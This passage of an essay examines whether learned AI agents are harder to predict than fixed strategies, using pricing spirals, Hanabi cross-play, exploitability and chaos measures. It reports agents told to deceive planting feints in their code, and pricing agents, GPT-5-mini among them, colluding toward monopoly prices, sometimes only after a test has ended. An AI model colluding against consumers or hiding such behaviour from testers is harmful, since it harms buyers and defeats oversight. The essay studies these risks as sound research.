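Much simpler rules can surprise their owners too. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook $2,198,177.95. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, followed the prices and explained them in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

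Eisen's figures, quoted in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, imply two fixed rules:

- profnath's new price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
- bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first keeps profnath slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. Together, though, the rules multiply both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every time each seller has updated once:

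price after n updates = starting price × 1.268^n

Prices grow exponentially when the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero when it is below 1. Profnath's multiplier was 0.9983, so any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have pushed prices up. At the actual markup, prices doubled roughly every three updates.

Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). If both sellers updated once a day, bordeebook's price would rise from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million in ten days. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price actually peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, before profnath noticed. Starting from the price of the cheapest used copy, the same rules would have reached the prices Eisen first saw in about 46 days.

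Anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted all of this with a calculator. But neither seller had to know the other's rule, and a seller looking only at its own would have seen nothing wrong. The surprise came from not knowing the opponent. A seller that learned from its sales would probably have been less surprising here, because selling no copies at two million dollars would have given it a reason to cut the price.

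### Learners that are easy to forecast

Erev and Roth (2007) argue in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* that learning can make people's behaviour easier to predict when each player has little influence on the others. Their models are "foresight-free", meaning that a player repeats what has worked well and ignores how its choices might affect the future. For example, a driver choosing a route barely affects the traffic, so they have little reason to try to influence other drivers' later choices. Drivers can also learn how fast other routes were from people who took them, so they have less need to experiment.

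An experiment by H. Danieli shows how much influence matters. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma 300 times, earning 1 point each for mutual cooperation and losing 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gained 10 points, while the player who had cooperated lost 10. When participants kept the same partner, they cooperated 65 per cent of the time in the last 50 rounds. Models in which players lack foresight can't explain this, because they predict that cooperation will decline. When the software randomly re-matched participants within groups of four after every round, a favour to the current partner was less likely to be returned, and cooperation in the last 50 rounds was only 15 per cent, much closer to what the models predict.

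Erev and Roth also describe a test of how accurately such a model can forecast play. For each action, the model keeps a score, which it updates after every round:

new score = 0.55 × old score + 0.45 × the action's latest payoff

A payoff from five rounds ago therefore counts only about 5 per cent as much as the latest one. The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(2.7 × score/S), where S is a running average of the gap between the player's payoff and the best one available in each round. If one of two actions has a score 0.5 higher than the other, the model picks it 79 per cent of the time when S is 1 and 66 per cent of the time when S is 2. Players who have missed out on more therefore behave more randomly.

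The researchers took the numbers 0.45 and 2.7 from a study of people making decisions alone, then used the model to predict play in ten randomly selected two-player games in which the payoffs always had the same total. An observer would have to watch about 17 other pairs play the same game to forecast a new pair's behaviour as accurately as the model did. The equilibrium prediction was only slightly more accurate than a forecast based on watching one pair.

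This is strong evidence that a learner's average behaviour can be predictable, even far from equilibrium. It is weaker evidence about large groups, because the formal forecasts were for two-player games and Danieli's groups had only four people. Erev and Roth also point out that cooperation can return in a large population if people stay in fixed pairs for even a few rounds, so each player's influence matters rather than the number of players. This helps to reconcile their argument with the finding of Sanders and colleagues that adding players makes chaos more common in random games. In those games, one player's change of action can alter everyone's payoffs, whereas one more car on a road hardly changes other drivers' journeys.

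The participants were people, so the result may not apply to software. Bichler and colleagues' short rule predicted the language-model agents that saw only a summary of their own results. The Q-learners with many prices to choose from were also predictable, but probably because they had learned so little.

### When the frozen policy is a neural network

One objection to the claim that learned agents may be harder to predict is that an analyst can switch off the learning and, if the policy is small enough, examine it completely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with their frozen sellers.

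For a large neural network, this reply is correct but much less useful. A network that takes a fixed number of inputs and always finishes its calculation has a finite list of responses, so the halting problem isn't an obstacle. Freezing the network keeps that list from changing, but the list is still too long to check. A network with only 128 yes-or-no inputs has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible input combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take around 10^22 years.

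People can often predict what hand-written code will do without listing its response to every situation. A person who reads tit for tat's program can see why it will retaliate in situations that nobody has tried. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such code with "opaque neural weights", which also specify behavior completely, but in a form that people can't follow. KataGo's network was public for years before a trained attacker exposed the weakness that let it lose large rings of stones.

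One possible way around this is to have a learned agent write a program that plays for it. In a second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, language-model agents wrote Python programs for ten-round games. Before each new match, each agent read the program its opponent had used in the last one and rewrote its own. During a match, the programs were fixed strategies that a person could read. This helps only if readers can tell what the code will do. Agents instructed to deceive put feints into their programs, although they didn't score much better than their opponents. An analyst also can't tell from one program what the agent will write for the next match.

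### Which comparison the claim survives

Fixed strategies as a class are no easier to predict than learners if any fixed program counts as a fixed strategy. Every learner is itself a program with an unchanging update rule, so the class includes all learners. Andrade and colleagues showed that some questions about the long-run path of learning are undecidable, but so are some questions about strategies that learn nothing.

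Some of the difference in predictability that people attribute to learning comes from comparing known opponents with unknown ones. The Amazon sellers used very simple rules, and the result still astonished observers. But learning makes prediction harder even when the analyst has the same information about both kinds of agent. An analyst who has the code for tit for tat and always defect can describe an endless match between them in one sentence, but will usually have to run two Q-learners to find out what happens. Past moves are also a poorer guide to what a learner will do next than to what a fixed strategy will do.

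The claim that learned agents are harder to predict than fixed strategies therefore holds best when the learners strongly affect one another and the fixed strategies are short, known rules that need little memory. It holds more for the actions and outcomes of particular matches than for averages over many players. Someone who needs predictable play would do better to choose a simple rule, and find out what rule the other side is using, than to train a large network and freeze it.

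## How much can testing reveal before learned agents meet?

Someone who can't read a trained network can still test it. The simplest test is to repeat the whole experiment, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the program's random draws), and count how often something goes wrong.

### Clean runs

Suppose a bad outcome has probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p, with 95 per cent confidence, after n clean runs:

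p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

What counts as a run depends on what testers want to know. They can play one frozen policy in 1,000 matches to put an upper bound on how often that policy fails. But if they want to know how often training produces a bad policy, those matches count as a single run, because they all share one training history.

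The formula also assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones. If tit for two tats played tit for tat a million times without being exploited, the formula would put the chance of exploitation below three in a million. Yet an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating exploits tit for two tats in every match. If a tester draws partners at random from a population, the limit applies to other random members of that population but not to an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

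Test results may also fail to carry over when the environment changes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Timo Klein in which the outcome Q-learners reached depended on how finely the range of prices was divided. Runs with one set of prices therefore don't establish what would happen with another.

### Partners that trained separately

Testers can at least vary an agent's partner. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then matched agents from different runs. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, compares the average score of pairs that trained together (D) with the average score of pairs that didn't (O). The proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

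In the laser tag game, two players with a limited field of view move around a grid and earn a point for each successful tag. Each score below is the sum of both players' points.

| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching two destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

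The last two games need little coordination, so a new partner hardly matters. In laser tag, the agents had come to depend on each other's habits, much like the rematched pricing agents.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the problem by training each agent against a mixture of earlier policies instead of a single partner. On the largest map, this lowered the score with the training partner slightly, to 18.72, but nearly tripled the score with an unfamiliar one, to 15.90.

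Cooperative games can produce even larger losses. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, and the team can score up to 25 points. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods. SAD was then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The "extra task" was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

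| Method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so testing agents only with their training partners would not have revealed the difference. The SAD agents had invented private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

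Other-Play prevents many such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training. The same method helps in a simple game where two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but two agents from separate runs then match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If training shuffles the nine identical levers, the only reliable choice is the tenth, and any two agents trained this way score 0.9.

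Even a good score with separately trained agents may not carry over to people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its average with people.

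### Better strangers

The gap has since narrowed, at least between agents trained by the same method. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents' scores still fell from 23.98 with their own copies to 17.36 with agents from other training runs. The gap was much smaller for agents trained with the paper's own method.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that separately trained agents can be fully compatible. Its method rewards agents for keeping their actions random during training. If this reward is large enough and each policy is a table of probabilities, learning in a cooperative game converges to the same joint policy from every starting point, so knowing the design is enough to forecast the outcome. In some games, however, the method can't find the best policy that avoids private codes.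 For neural networks, the evidence is experimental and includes a new record for Hanabi agents trained with different random seeds.

Changing the seed is a mild test, though, because all the agents still share the same code. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that agents with the same architecture may retain implicit knowledge about each other. It therefore pairs each agent with 40 others from four training methods, but acknowledges that these can't represent every possible unfamiliar agent.

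Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked how much the shared code matters. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, then trained eight agents with each. After they discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners, agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, compared with 4.85 for agents from different versions. For this method and game, different seeds were a good substitute for different code. But one team wrote all the versions, so they may vary less than versions written by independent programmers would.

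Wolski and colleagues also warn against counting every pairing as separate evidence. Eight agents form 28 pairs but come from only eight training runs. Three of the agents from one version were unusually weak, and 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of them.

Language-model agents seem to lose less when they meet a different model, though the evidence is thin. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with copies of itself. Teams with one Grok agent scored between those two averages. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, and all six coordinated worse than teams of identical models, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Most did better on the parts of the task that needed no coordination.

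Two copies of the same model can also fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents choose a convention and justify it as the only "natural" one, even when their partner has chosen another. Telling agents in the prompt that both players were the same model in different roles made coordination worse.

### Exploitability

All these tests sample possible partners, whereas exploitability measures how much the most damaging opponent could gain against a policy. To measure it, the tester freezes the policy and finds the best response to it. In matching pennies, suppose a frozen policy shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent that wins when the coins differ can always show tails and earn an average of 0.2 points a round, so the exploitability is 0.2. A policy that chooses heads or tails with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

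Lanctot and colleagues measure a whole set of strategies by adding up what each player could gain from switching to its best response while the others keep theirs. The total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

When the game isn't zero-sum, an opponent's gain can be smaller than the harm it causes. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit for two tats earns an average of 1 point a round more than it would by always cooperating, but tit for two tats loses 1.5.

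In a small game, the best response can be exact. For the frozen pricing agents, the value V of each state s must satisfy:

V(s) = the highest value, over all 15 prices, of profit + 0.95 × V(next state)

A computer can start with any guesses for the 225 values and apply the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. It never has to list all 15^225 possible policies, a number with 265 digits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this method to find the profitable deviations that the test with a single price cut had missed. They recount that den Boer and colleagues had earlier argued that a proper test must cover every possible deviation, but had managed this only for two prices.

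An agent can do well against a list of opponents and still be highly exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues compared their method with an older one on a six-card form of poker. Their agents won more against a fixed set of opponents, but the older method eventually produced less exploitable play. Someone choosing between the two methods would have to decide whether to prepare for likely opponents or for the most damaging one.

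With large networks, testers have to train an attacker, as researchers did in Go, and the attacker's success gives only a lower limit on how exploitable the network is. Exploitability also doesn't show whether a real opponent will find the weakness. The pricing agents could have profited from each other's weaknesses for thousands of rounds but never did.

### Choosing a strategy as a game

A firm that buys pricing software chooses a trained policy and also how quickly it will go on learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat this choice as a game in its own right, which they call a meta-game. Their method has four steps:

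1. Train many policies, then sort them by how well they do with their training partner and against a best response.
2. Combine each group of policies with several learning speeds. Each combination is one option for a firm.
3. Draw a policy for each option, play the options against each other for a fixed number of rounds, and enter the profits in a payoff table. Policies that trained together never meet.
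4. Find the equilibria of this table, then repeat the process with new draws.

In one equilibrium between Q-learners in the standard market, both sellers chose policies that were collusive but exploitable, and let them learn quickly. The profit gain was about 70 per cent after 10,000 rounds. When one seller had lower costs, collusion did not survive in equilibrium, because that seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76 per cent with even more unequal costs, but their sellers had to use the same learning settings.

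For language models, each option combined an instruction with a record of earlier play. Luo and colleagues tested six options for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini over 50 rounds in a market with four prices. The table shows the two options that formed equilibria and, for comparison, the plain model.

| Instruction | Earlier play in the record | Share in the mixed equilibrium | Profit gain against a random option |
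|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the other seller's strategy and respond to it | Against tit for tat | 44% | 37% |
| None | Against a robustly collusive Q-learner | 56% | 26% |
| None | None | 0% | 11% |

Both sellers choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. Profits are close to the monopoly level in either equilibrium, and also when one seller chooses the first option and the other chooses the second. But neither option does nearly as well against an opponent drawn evenly from all six, as the last column shows. The forecast of near-monopoly profits therefore depends on both sellers choosing one of these two options and expecting the other to do the same.

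The result also depends on which options are tested. In a separate test of another learning method, Luo and colleagues added a Q-learner with random starting values. It became part of the equilibria, although it had done poorly against most other Q-learners. A test of six hand-picked options for one model can show that collusion is a stable choice within that set, but it might no longer be stable if a seventh were added.

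### Looking for cycles and chaos

Other tests examine the path of learning itself. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, record the learners' parameters during training and apply tools from the study of chaos. These include:

- The Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearby paths separate. It is negative near a fixed point, about zero for a cycle and positive for chaos.
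- The correlation dimension, which is about 0 for a point, 1 for a loop and a fraction above 1 for chaos.
- A recurrence plot, which marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Evenly spaced diagonal lines indicate a repeating cycle.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied these measures to neural-network Q-learners in four two-player games and a task with three agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exponent was about zero and the dimension 0.44, which they interpret as the agents' behaviour settling at a fixed point. In matching pennies, the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension 1.15. Both values suggest chaos by the criteria above, but they describe the behaviour as cycling, which fits the recurrence plot better. Random exploration also pushes nearby paths apart, so a noisy cycle can resemble chaos.

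Small changes in the settings altered the pattern. In matching pennies, the learners settled at a fixed point if random exploration eventually stopped. If some exploration remained, the recurrence plots looked like this:

| | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random actions | Clear cycle | Noisier cycle |
| 40% random actions | First signs of chaos | Almost pure noise |

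Rudd-Jones and colleagues also report that cycling fades as the discount factor approaches 1, which is hard to reconcile with the clear cycle at 0.99. The main measurements come from eight seeds, so a pattern that appeared in none of them could still occur in up to 31 per cent of runs.

These tools need a recorded path, so they can't replace a forecast made before training, but sink equilibria are determined by the payoffs alone. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of which pattern a learner's design will produce.

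### Learning after the test

If an agent keeps learning after a test, the tested policy is only its starting point. A thousand runs without a failure are evidence that the tested version rarely fails, but a later update can produce a version that fails every time. Each update can also change how exploitable the agent is.

Testers can let the agents learn during the test, as Luo and colleagues did, but the result then depends on how long the test runs. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which collusion faded after sellers changed partners and returned after roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about 14 months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes. A three-month test of those sellers, about 10,000 rounds, would have ended while prices were still competitive.

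Even with frozen weights, a language model can behave differently depending on its record of earlier play. The second and third options in the GPT-5-mini table use the same model with no strategic instruction, and differ only in that record. With an empty record, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at collusive prices. With a record of successful cooperation, it kept profits near the monopoly level when it met a copy of itself. A test that begins with an empty record could therefore pass a pricing agent that would collude once its record had filled up.
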